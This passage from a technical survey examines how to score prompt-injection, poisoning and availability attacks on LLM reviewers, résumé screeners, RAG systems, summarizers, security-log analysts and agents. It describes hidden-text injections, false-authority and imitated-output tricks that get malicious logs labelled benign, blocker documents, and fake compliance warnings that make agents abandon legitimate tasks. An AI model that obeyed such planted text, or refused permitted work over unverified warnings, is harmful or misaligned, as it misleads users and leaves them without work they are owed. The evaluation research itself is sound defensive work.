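The attack on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time by one rule and never by another. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks far more robust than GPT-4o-mini on scores, but slightly less robust on negative cues. The last column is the hardest to interpret, because the number of criticisms in a review can fall for many reasons. If that number rose in about as many papers as it fell, the column would mostly reflect noise. Small percentages in the "score rose" column could also be noise.

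An author who wants a paper accepted cares about the decision, so *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) weights changes by their consequences. The reviewer in the study gave up to 35 points, which mapped to seven bands from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The vulnerability measure normally assigns a severity of 0.9 to a move from any reject band to any accept band. It assigns 0.4 to a move into or out of the borderline band, and 0.1 to a move to a higher band on the same side of borderline. The weights are a judgment about what matters, but they distinguish a changed decision from a slightly better rejection.

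Results for GPT-5-mini show why this is useful. One attack raised its average score by 1.84 points out of 35, yet none of the 15 attacks increased its acceptance rate for papers. The most damaging attack on the open model Mistral Small 22B raised its acceptance rate by 86 percentage points. Another attack, also meant to raise scores, lowered Falcon 3 10B's acceptance rate by 33 percentage points. A scorer that counted any change of decision as a success would count the resulting rejections as successes, even though the attacker wanted the papers accepted.

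Sahoo and colleagues also measure the size of the rise in score, counting a fall as zero. This fits the submitting author's interest but biases the measure upward. If rescoring moved every paper up or down by 2 points with equal probability, the average change would be zero, but the average rise by this rule would be 1 point. The measure therefore needs a baseline from unaltered papers. The dataset does include one group with an undisputed right answer. These 30 blank conference templates have no scientific content, so they should be rejected whatever hidden text they contain.

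### A decision and its reasons

Systems often return several things, such as a decision, a finding on each requirement and an explanation. An attack can corrupt any of them, so checking only the decision may miss some of the damage.

Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and in all 93 cases the reasons also acquired a new problem, such as a conflict with the decision or with the evidence in the résumé. Among the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, only 8 (0.4 per cent) had a new problem in the reasons. For these models, whether the decision changed was therefore a good indicator of whether the rest of the record was sound. The eight cases would still matter to an employer who passed the findings on to a human interviewer or had to explain a rejection.

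### Correct, wrong, missing and invented values

The output of an extraction system consists entirely of separate fields. If a system reads invoices and fills in a payment form, for example, the scorer needs to know whether the invoice contains a value for each field and, if so, what it is.

| Field | Correct entry | System returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 4471 | 4471 | Correct value |
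| Account number | 4471 | 9902 | Wrong value in a valid format |
| Account number | 4471 | Nothing | Missing value |
| Discount | None offered | 10% | Invented value |

These outcomes have different consequences. A missing account number delays the payment until somebody fills it in, while a wrong one may send the money to a thief. An invented discount costs the supplier money, and a test that checks only the fields with a known value would miss it.

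Average accuracy over all fields can hide a serious attack. Suppose the system reads 100 invoices with ten fields each, and an attacker changes the account number on 30 of them. If every other field is right, 97 per cent of the fields are correct, but 30 per cent of the payments go to the wrong account. An evaluation should therefore report the error rate for the field that the attacker wants to change.

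When a document contains hidden text, the scorer has to decide whether to judge output against the machine-readable text or the visible page. If a résumé lists "Maven" and "Gradle" in white letters on a white page, a system that extracts them as skills has copied the machine-readable text correctly but has added two skills that a recruiter wouldn't see on the page. One of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors compares the two versions by giving a model both the page images and the extracted text and asking what appears only in the text. They had no hiring decisions for the résumés, so they could measure how often applicants hide text but not how often it helps them.

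### Wrong answers from poisoned documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems answer questions by retrieving documents from a large collection and adding them to the model's input. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds documents to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages that feed it, to try to change the answers.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 poisoning attacks on 15 sets of questions. The system used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. In the targeted attacks, the attacker chose a specific wrong answer for each of 100 questions. Some of the poisoned documents contained an instruction to give that answer, and others only supported it.

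The benchmark has separate measures for the user's interest and the attacker's. Accuracy is the share of questions with a correct answer, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share with the attacker's answer. A language model judged both. The researchers excluded questions that produced the attacker's answer even without an attack. This removes chance successes, but the system may still be unable to answer some of the remaining questions correctly. Its accuracy without an attack was 82 per cent on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, so accuracy under attack on those questions should be compared with that figure.

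The two measures need not add up to 100 per cent. The table shows results for one attack, which used supporting text without an instruction. For each question, the expanded versions include either 5 or 30 extra documents supporting the correct answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 27% | 62% | 11% |
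| Natural Questions, 5 documents added | 98% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Natural Questions, 30 documents added | 98% | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO, 5 documents added | 97% | 34% | 30% | 36% |

In the last row, from a collection of Bing searches, the attacker got the chosen answer 30 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by 63 percentage points. More than a third of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted, and the ASR does not count them. They may have been other wrong answers, which would mislead a user, or admissions that the system didn't know, which would leave the user to look elsewhere. The benchmark does not separate the two.

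In a different group of attacks, the attacker wants the model to answer "I don't know". The same words therefore count as a success in one part of the benchmark and as neither outcome in another. This is reasonable because the attackers have different goals, but averaging the ASR over all 13 attacks would combine wrong answers with missing answers.

Accuracy is also needed to judge defences. TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved documents before the model answers, cut the ASR of the attack in the table from 62 to 5 per cent on the original Natural Questions. Accuracy rose from 27 to 68 per cent, still 14 points lower than with no attack or defence. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the filter often discarded every retrieved document, including harmless ones.

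### Why a valid format proves little

Developers often have a program check a model's output before using it. The program may accept only "yes" or "no", or require a date in the date field. These checks are useful because they catch a refusal or an off-topic paragraph before another program tries to process it. They turn some wrong outputs into missing ones, which a person can deal with.

However, passing these checks is no evidence of integrity, because the attacker's preferred output is usually a permitted one. For example, an applicant may want a "yes" from a program that accepts "yes" or "no", and a thief's account number has the right number of digits. In the retrieval benchmark, one instruction-based attack on a set of yes/no questions left 3 per cent of the answers correct and produced the attacker's answer 96 per cent of the time. A check for "yes" or "no" would presumably have accepted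 nearly all of the attacker's answers.

The definition of success can include a format check. Sahoo and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the review was not valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, because a conference's software could not have read it.

Checking whether the parts of an output agree with each other is stronger, but an attacker can change all the parts to match. In one example from Roy and colleagues, the attack changed a rejection to a place on the shortlist, changed the finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met", and changed the explanation to fit. Because the record was consistent, only a comparison with the résumé would have exposed the attack. If the source document itself contains false claims, the check has to use information the attacker does not control, such as a former employer's confirmation or the account number a company already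 holds for its supplier.

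## Faithful summaries under attack

A long email has many acceptable summaries, whereas a label or an account number has one right value. Two careful readers will choose different details and wording, so a scorer can't mark a summary wrong just because it differs from a reference summary. An attacker may be able to hide a problem by getting the model to leave out one sentence or call the problem "minor". The summary can then mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true.

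### Four ways to spoil a summary

The crudest failure is replacement, where the user gets some other text instead of a summary. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. Of those they confirmed, 99 per cent were meant to override the model's task, for example by asking for random numbers. They then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these instructions, in four formats, and asked for summaries. They read all 5,200 outputs and counted an attack as successful when the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarizing, which happened in 81 runs (1.6 per cent). Another 654 runs ended in errors, which they attribute to pages too long for the model. They warn against taking low success rates on long inputs as evidence of resistance.

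When an attacker inserts content, the user gets a normal summary plus the attacker's addition. Permiso, a security company, got Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an email and then add a fake security alert with a link. TechSpot reported a similar attack on Google's Gemini, in which hidden text added a false warning about a compromised Gmail account. The alert is more convincing in a summary than in the email because it appears in the assistant's layout.

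An omission leaves out a material fact, one that could change what the reader decides. A slanted judgment keeps the facts but uses wording or emphasis to push the reader towards a different view. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example of slant without an attack. A human summary of a news article reports that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

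One attack can cause several of these failures. Forcepoint, another security company, hid text in an email and had an assistant summarize the email ten times with the text and ten times without it. All ten clean summaries gave the right contact name and deadline. None of the attacked summaries gave either, and all ten contained a false sum of money and a false date. The attack resembles a near-target injection, since the result still looks like a summary of the email.

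### What word overlap can detect

Suppose the buyer of a building asks a model for a one-sentence summary of an inspection report, and the seller has tampered with the file. A person who read the original report wrote this reference summary: "The inspector visited the site on Monday, checked the boilers, the wiring and the stairs, and found a gas leak in the basement."

The usual form of ROUGE-1, the simplest of the ROUGE family of word-overlap scores, combines precision and recall:

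ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

The table applies this formula to five possible summaries, along with two other checks.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Does the report support it? | Does it mention the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "An inspection of boilers, wiring and stairs on Monday revealed that gas is escaping in the basement." | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
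| Replacement: "Roses need plenty of sun and regular watering." | 0.06 | No | No |
| Insertion: the reference, followed by "Acme Repairs is the best local firm." | 0.87 | Not the last sentence, unless the checker also reads the seller's hidden text | Yes |
| Omission: "The inspector visited the site on Monday and checked the boilers, the wiring and the stairs." | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| Slant: the reference, but with "found little beyond a gas leak" | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |

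All 16 words of the summary with the omission appear in the 23-word reference, so it scores 32/39, or 0.82. Only 10 of the faithful summary's 17 words do, so it scores 20/40, or 0.50. ROUGE-1 ranks three of the spoiled summaries above the faithful one, the only one the buyer could safely rely on, because the leak takes up few words and the faithful summary uses different words from the reference.

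Word-overlap metrics do detect when a summary has been replaced with one of a different source. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes an accidental test of this. The organizers discovered that some of GPT-4's minutes were paired with the wrong meetings. They checked 91 meetings by hand and found 45 mismatches. Almost every metric, including the older ones based on shared words, gave the mismatched minutes much lower scores.

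Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, report less encouraging results for subtler attacks. They hid instructions in web pages and compared each model's summaries of the clean and altered versions. By their own reading of the outputs, the attack worked on 29 per cent of pages with Llama 4 Scout and 16 per cent with Gemma 9B, both now old models. ROUGE-L, which rewards shared words in the same order, averaged 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. A measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, slightly higher for the model on which the attack worked more often.

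Most of those attacks failed, yet the average overlap between the two summaries was only about 0.3. Much of the difference probably came from ordinary variation in wording. Verma and Yadav did not measure that variation by comparing two summaries of the same clean page.

### Checking statements against the source

Factual consistency metrics do without a reference summary. They test whether the source supports what the summary states, often with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied six of them to long documents, one summary sentence at a time. For each sentence sⱼ, they retrieved the K most similar passages in the source, scored the sentence against each passage and kept the best score:

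score(sⱼ) = maxₖ M(sⱼ, dⱼₖ)

Here M is the metric and dⱼₖ is the k-th passage retrieved for that sentence. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

This calculation doesn't account for facts that the summary leaves out. Deleting the sentence about a gas leak only removes one term from the average, and the score may rise if that sentence was hard to verify. If scores run from 0 to 1, inserting one false sentence in a summary of ten lowers the average by at most 0.1. The lowest sentence score is a better indicator of insertion than the average.

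These metrics also treat the source as the truth, which is a problem under attack. A fake alert hidden in an email is part of that email, so a checker that reads the raw file may find the alert fully supported. Mujahid and colleagues tested the metrics with seven kinds of edit that should leave the score unchanged, including adding an unrelated sentence from the source. This requirement is fair when the source has not been tampered with. In an attack, the unrelated sentence may be the attacker's, so the scorer has to check the summary against a clean copy of the source. Researchers have one because they planted the text themselves, but the user of an email assistant usually doesn't.

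All six metrics also reacted to edits that preserved the meaning. UniEval, for example, failed on all three datasets when a statement was rewritten as a logically equivalent negative. A small fall in score after an attack may therefore reflect only new phrasing. Newer metrics are not always better in this respect. In a study of short hotel descriptions, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that simple measures such as word overlap outperformed most trained metrics on unfamiliar material. However, that study examined unsupported statements, so it doesn't show that word overlap can detect omissions.

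### Looking for what is missing

Detecting an omission requires some idea of what the summary should contain. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) distinguishes factual precision, which concerns whether the statements in a text are right, from factual recall, which concerns whether the text includes the important facts. Most early metrics for long texts measured only precision. With a list of required facts, recall is easy to define:

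recall = required facts that the summary states correctly / required facts

The one-sentence summary without the gas leak has perfect precision, but if the leak is the only required fact, its recall is zero. Forcepoint fixed its list of facts before running the test, so it could not afterwards pick the ones that happened to change. It also listed the false claims it expected to appear, which recall alone would miss if the summary still included the true facts.

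The hard part is deciding which facts belong on the list. A list of everything in the source would penalize good summaries, because a short note can properly leave out many true details. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied medical notes that models write from recorded consultations. When two models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, but they were a different pair of models grading different details.

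Model judges detected omissions poorly in a test by Fox and colleagues, so the simpler method of giving a model the source and the summary and asking whether anything important is missing may be unreliable. The test used pairs of notes that differed by one error. Four of the eight judges checked only whether the consultation supported the note, and the other four also checked whether anything important was missing. When the error was added or altered content, the judges ranked the flawed note below the version without the error 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50 to 63 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The four judges that looked for missing information scored 54 to 63 per cent. Fox and colleagues suggest that a false statement gives the judge something to check, while an omission does not.

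Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One such method flagged 25 per cent of the notes with omissions and 3 per cent of the clean ones. Another flagged 37 per cent and 6 per cent, respectively. Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when the note mentions the missing fact again under another heading. These tests also included no attacks. If a model draws up the list from a document that contains a planted instruction, the instruction may affect the list as well. A researcher can avoid this by making the list before planting the instruction.

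In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the summary's likelihood under a language model. The likelihood should fall if the summary states the fact and change little if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of summaries, this separated omissions from complete summaries with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.64 for the best method that only compared texts. However, the likelihood also fell when they merely reworded the fact, and after they corrected for this, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method also needs somebody to name the fact in advance.

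A judge model can look reliable if nobody tests it on omissions. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) used eight kinds of deliberate error to study how two judge models arrive at their ratings of summaries. The errors included misspellings, swapped names and changed numbers, but none removed a fact.

### Measuring slant

The sentence "found little beyond a gas leak" passes every check in the inspection table. Measuring slant requires judging the impression a summary gives, and people and models often disagree about this. Pastorino and Moosavi had three models vote on whether each of 15,499 news summaries presented its subject through a particular interpretive lens, then compared a sample of 320 with expert labels. The experts agreed with 78 per cent of the models' "framed" labels and saw framing in 16 per cent of the summaries the models had labelled "not framed". The models' labels are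 good enough to compare rates over thousands of summaries, but are weak evidence about any one summary.

Framing is also common without an attack. By the same measure, about 53 per cent of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31 per cent of those on health and science. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that several older models changed the framing of the source in roughly 15 to 35 per cent of summaries. Measures of slant therefore need a baseline from summaries of the same documents produced without the attack.

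Counting positive and negative words takes less effort, but a stable tone is poor evidence that an attack failed. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that hidden instructions in scientific papers hardly altered the vocabulary or sentiment of the models' reviews, although in the most effective position they led to a score of 8 for 62.7 per cent of papers. The average number of negative comments did fall when Lin and colleagues edited papers' wording instead of adding instructions.

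### Hostile text in security logs

Omission and slant matter a great deal to a security analyst who relies on a model to read logs. An intruder writes part of the log by sending a request, because the log records details that the sender chooses, such as the web address requested and the username tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested what happens when those details include text aimed at the model.

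The study, from May 2026, used one model, GPT-4o mini, which was already old. It combined four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks, giving 48 conditions. Each condition had 120 malicious logs and 80 benign ones, and the attack text appeared only in the malicious logs. Success was defined separately for each task:

- In classification, the model labelled a malicious log "benign".
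- In summarization, the output accepted the injected instruction, omitted the attack or ended in a benign judgment that the log contradicted.
- In remediation, where the model advises on what to do, it recommended no action or discouraged escalation.

Two of the four attacks mostly failed. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked in classification and reached at most 15 per cent elsewhere. Text made to look encoded never worked. The other two attacks were a false claim of authority and an imitation of trusted output, such as a fake end to the log followed by a verdict. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

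| Task and attack | Plain prompt | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification, imitated output | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summarization, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarization, imitated output | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Remediation, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
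| Remediation, imitated output | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main rates at 7 to 9 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The 96 per cent is the most striking result. In that condition, the scorer found no output with an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that checked only for the label would have missed every success. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the planted conclusion. The absence of labels is a little puzzling, because the paper's sample of a successful summary describes the log entry as "classified as benign". The scorer may have counted only a separate label, not the word in running text.

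The study did not test malicious logs without planted text, which would be the natural baseline. The encoded-looking attack is a fair substitute because those logs also recorded real intrusions and contained extra text. The scorer counted no successes among them, so it evidently does not count GPT-4o mini's ordinary summaries as successful attacks, and chance probably explains very little of the 96 per cent.

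Summarization looks far more vulnerable than classification, but a summary can fail in several ways, while a classification fails only if the label is "benign". Downgrading a log from "malicious" to "suspicious" did not count. Such downgrades occurred in fewer than 8 per cent of cases in every classification condition, so including them would raise the rate for imitated output from 17 per cent to at most 25. Most of the difference between the tasks is therefore real for that attack. False authority succeeded more often in classification (68 per cent) than in summarization (49 per cent). Attacks on remediation succeeded less often, but in each success the model advised doing nothing about a real intrusion.

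With restricted output, the model could return only one of a few permitted labels or prewritten sentences. Across all tasks and attacks, average attack success was 26.6 per cent with the plain prompt, 17.3 per cent with marked fields, and 11.8 per cent with both marked fields and restricted output. The restriction removes free text in which a model might repeat the attacker's words or understate the evidence. But it applies only after the model has processed the log, and a benign answer is still permitted, so a model misled by a false claim of authority can return one.

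The average also obscures the fact that one attack became more successful. Compared with marked fields alone, restricted output roughly halved the success rate of both attacks on summaries, but the success rate of false authority rose from 15 to 33 per cent in classification and from 11 to 20 per cent in remediation. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice gives the false authority more weight, although "suspicious" was one of the permitted labels. The average is low partly because it includes two attacks that rarely worked. An attacker who picked the best attack for each task would still succeed 33 per cent of the time in classification, 38 per cent in summarization and 20 per cent in remediation.

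The summarization criterion combines failures that call for different remedies. Comparing the summary with the log could expose a false verdict of "benign", but finding an omission would take a list of facts. A softened description might pass both checks. The 96 per cent figure does not separate these failures. The logs were also synthetic. Real logs contain truncated and reformatted fields, which could make an attack easier or harder.

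A further comparison suggests that these figures may not apply to other models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings and ran it under the same 48 conditions. The simulation predicted that direct commands would get 92 per cent of malicious logs past a classifier with the plain prompt, but GPT-4o mini let none through.

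## When refusal is what the attacker wants

In an availability attack, hostile data cause a system to refuse, stop or stall on legitimate work. For an intruder who can write to a log, a model that refuses to read the log may be nearly as useful as one that summarizes it misleadingly. The refusal test used for chatbots counts these attacks as failures when they succeed.

### Documents that block an answer

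In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their attacker wants to stop the system from answering a chosen question. For example, a business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary. The attacker can add one document to the collection and repeatedly edit it based on the system's replies, but cannot change anyone else's documents. They call the added document a blocker document and the attack jamming. They argue that a refusal is stealthier than a wrong answer because nobody can fact-check it and models often refuse for ordinary reasons.

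A question counts as jammed if the system answers it before the attacker adds the blocker and does not answer it afterwards:

jamming rate = questions answered before but not after / questions answered before

The jamming rate excludes questions that the system could not answer before the attack, because nobody has a reason to block them. It includes questions that the system originally answered incorrectly, which suits an attacker who may want to suppress any reply. But this means the rate is not the share of useful answers lost, because replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" is an improvement for the user.

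The main experiment used six open models, all now old, and 100 questions from each of two datasets. An automated search produced blockers that contained no instruction to the model. They jammed 28 to 73 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the dataset, the retrieval method and the kind of refusal the attacker wanted. More than 97 per cent of the blockers appeared among the five documents retrieved for their question. None appeared for any other question tested, so someone checking the system with different questions would not have noticed the attack.

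A plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse also worked, but its success depended heavily on the reason it told the model to give. In one setting with Llama 2 7B, it jammed 90 per cent of questions when the model was told to say that the documents lacked the information, but only 34 per cent when the model was told to say that it could not provide false or misleading information. A single success rate for "refusal attacks" would hide this difference.

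Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that such scores partly measure a model's reluctance to give unsafe answers, which blocker documents exploit. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, but a test that rewards refusal can't detect this weakness.

### False warnings and cautious agents

An agent may also abandon a job because of a fabricated warning. Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* using AgentAbstain, a set of simulated workplace tasks that come in pairs, with one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. Xiao took the versions that call for action and added a fake "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD" to a document, note or message that the agent would read. The official records stayed the same, so the agent should still have finished the task, after checking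 the warning if necessary.

Xiao used only the 51 of the 63 pairs in which the added text reached the agent through a tool's output. Agents never received the warning in the other 12, so including those pairs would have made them look robust to it.

Induced over-abstention is the percentage of the 51 pairs in which the agent completes the clean task but fails the same task with the warning. Each model ran once with its normal prompt and once with an added instruction to put restraint first.

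| Model | Over-abstention, normal prompt | Over-abstention, cautious prompt | Clean tasks completed, normal / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 64.7 | 98 / 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 41.2 | 88 / 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 86.3 | 96 / 96 |

The instruction to be cautious made the attack more successful against all three models. The effect was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which had resisted the attack best without the instruction. That model still completed clean tasks at the same rate, so a developer who tested the instruction only on clean tasks would have missed the problem.

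GPT-5.4 seems to have been the least affected, but partly because a task that the agent fails anyway cannot count as a success for the attacker, and with the cautious prompt it completed only 71 per cent of the clean tasks. Among the tasks it completed when clean, the warning prevented completion of about 31 per cent with the normal prompt and 58 per cent with the cautious one. With the cautious prompt, it no longer completed 17 of the tasks it had completed despite the warning, yet over-abstention rose by only 7 pairs. Dividing by the number of tasks completed when clean, as Shafran and colleagues do, corrects for the tasks that the agent fails anyway. Readers still need the clean completion rate to see how much work is lost to the caution itself.

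These figures don't distinguish ordinary failures from halts, and with one run per task, some failures are surely accidental. But chance would also turn some failures into successes, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, no task with a warning went from failure under the normal prompt to success under the cautious one.

Xiao also tested a genuine reason to stop, a legal hold on a document, in seven tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped every time when the text was worded as a warning and never when it stated the same facts neutrally. The other two models also stopped more often for the warning, but the differences could be due to chance. In a second set of seven tasks, about publishing, the gap disappeared for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reversed for Gemini 3 Flash. This is weak evidence of a general weakness, but in at least some settings an agent may stop for a false alarm and continue despite a real restriction.

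### Checking where a warning comes from

Xiao's remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, instructs the agent to check a claimed risk against official records or the content itself before stopping the task. Each text also carries a provenance tag stating how far the agent should trust the text's source. The table gives the percentage of 15 document tasks that each model completed despite a false warning.

| Model | Normal prompt | Cautious prompt | Verify-Before-Abstain |
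|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80 | 27 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 33 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 13 | 100 |

The rule did much better than the cautious prompt, mostly because it avoided the damage that prompt caused. Compared with the normal prompt, the rule gained only three tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini 3 Flash.

The experimenter supplied the tags and knew the source of every text. A real system would have to identify each text's source itself and protect the tags from tampering. Xiao tested forged tags that made the false warning look trustworthy, and little changed. The three models abandoned 0, 20 and 7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0, 27 and 0 per cent with truthful tags. In the runs that Xiao inspected, agents compared the warning with the official record.

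When the attacker also altered the official record, the models stopped in 93 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Xiao treats this as correct behaviour because the record now showed a real restriction, but the attacker has still stopped the work. These runs should count as passes in a test of the agent's judgment and as successful attacks in a test of the whole system's security.

An agent can also be too distrustful and ignore a genuine mark of confidentiality because it comes from a low-trust source. In seven publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 leaked confidential content twice with the normal prompt and three times with the rule, while Gemini 3 Flash's leaks fell from four to one. The sample is too small to show whether the rule helps or harms confidentiality.

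### Why an agent stops

A refusal may be a defense against an attack, the result of one, or unrelated to any attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that separates these cases by sorting agents' reasons for stopping into five groups. The agents work at a command line on 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organizing files, and face 56 attacks designed to steal credentials, weaken access controls or do other damage.

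| Reason | What happened | Did the attack cause the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized injection | The agent identified a hostile instruction and rejected it | Yes, though the planted instruction failed |
| Fake rule | The agent accepted a planted business rule that forbade the work | Yes, and this may have been the attacker's aim |
| Fake error | The agent accepted a planted message about a missing file or bad input | Yes, and this may have been the attacker's aim |
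| Missing capability | The agent reported that it lacked a tool or permission | Not on this evidence alone |
| Environment failure | A genuine software error prevented progress | No |

In an earlier snapshot of the data, a judge model labelled 100 of 37,836 attacked runs as refusals. The agent failed to complete the user's task in 98 of those 100. Nguyen and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognized the injection, and it completed the task in none of them. Thirteen of the 14 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs often ended early because of a spending limit, so recognition may not be the reason the tasks were left unfinished.

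The full results show how little the refusal rate reveals. These are percentages for four models, all since superseded, with no defence in place.

| Model | Refusal rate | ASR | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.2 | 8.4 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 42.5 |

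GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same attack success rate (ASR) and almost the same refusal rate, but Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate fell by 22 percentage points under attack, while GPT-5-Nano's hardly fell. GPT-5 never refused and finished nearly all its work, but it often carried out the attacker's instructions as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR of the four, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because of the spending limit. An agent that runs out of money has neither refused nor obeyed, so the lost work shows up only in the completion rate.

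The completion rates without an attack come from one run of each of the 40 tasks, so small differences could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 22 points is less likely to be.

### Recognizing a refusal

Studies of chatbots often detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot help with that", but refusals in other tasks vary more. Shafran and colleagues asked one blocked system how many seasons a television series had. It replied that the documents covered the programme's production and release but did not give the number. This reply scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the system's original answer and only 0.34 for similarity to the refusal the attacker wanted. Similarity scores did not reliably separate blocked questions from the rest, so Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each reply answered the question. They also searched for "I don't know", which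 the system was instructed to say when it could not answer.

Agents are harder to score because they can refuse one request and carry out another. The judge in INFUSE chooses between "compromised", "not compromised" and "outright refusal". A separate field records whether the agent rejected the planted instructions at any point, even if it then completed the user's task. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed a planted request to enable remote access, declined it and continued writing documentation. Nguyen and colleagues list the run as a refusal, although the agent did what a user would want.

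Agents may also recognize hostile instructions more often than a refusal rate of at most 1 per cent suggests. Human annotators agreed on a label that could be compared with the judge's for 211 runs, and in 34 of these they found that the agent had recognized the hostile instruction and not acted on it. The sample can't give an overall rate because it deliberately included many runs on which judge models disagreed, as well as runs with defences.

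An agent's final message is not enough to establish that it refused. Xiao recorded both the judge's verdict on the response and whether the agent had called the critical tool, because an agent may act first, for example by making a payment, and then apologize and acknowledge the restriction.

When a task has a definite answer, a scorer can count any response with no extractable answer as a refusal. This rule catches unusually worded refusals, replies that end before reaching a conclusion, answers in the wrong format, and the paragraph about gardening from the résumé example. Counting all of these is reasonable when measuring availability, because the user has no answer in any of these cases. However, "no answer" is a more accurate name for the measure, which should not be used as evidence that a model detected an attack.

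*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) counts a refusal when a model gives a refusal-style response or when a separate filter labels the input unsafe. In one test, each prompt contained two harmless questions. When these were general knowledge questions, Llama 3 refused the second one 4 per cent of the time. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused the second question 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 62 to 5 per cent. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data, so these results count against the defence only if the second question was part of the trusted instruction.

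The same study tested filters on harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, rejected 58.5 per cent of them, compared with 9.1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts. Removing the words reduced the rate only to 47.7 per cent, so most of the gap came from other features of the prompts. Removing them cut the rate for another filter, ProtectAI, from 53.9 to 23.8 per cent. If a filter is this sensitive to particular words, an attacker could get a document blocked just by adding them.

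### What defences do for availability

Wang and colleagues examined 41 defences against prompt injection, published up to October 2025. All 41 were designed to protect integrity and 17 were also designed to protect confidentiality, but none was designed to protect availability. A defence that makes the model ignore planted commands can still protect availability, because the model will also ignore a planted command to refuse. It is less likely to help against a blocker document that contains no instruction, or a false warning that looks like ordinary information.

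Eight of the 41 defences may make matters worse because they reject the whole run when they find hostile text anywhere in the model's input. An attacker who wants to stop the work can then do so by planting text that the defence will detect. Such a defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by disabling the agent.

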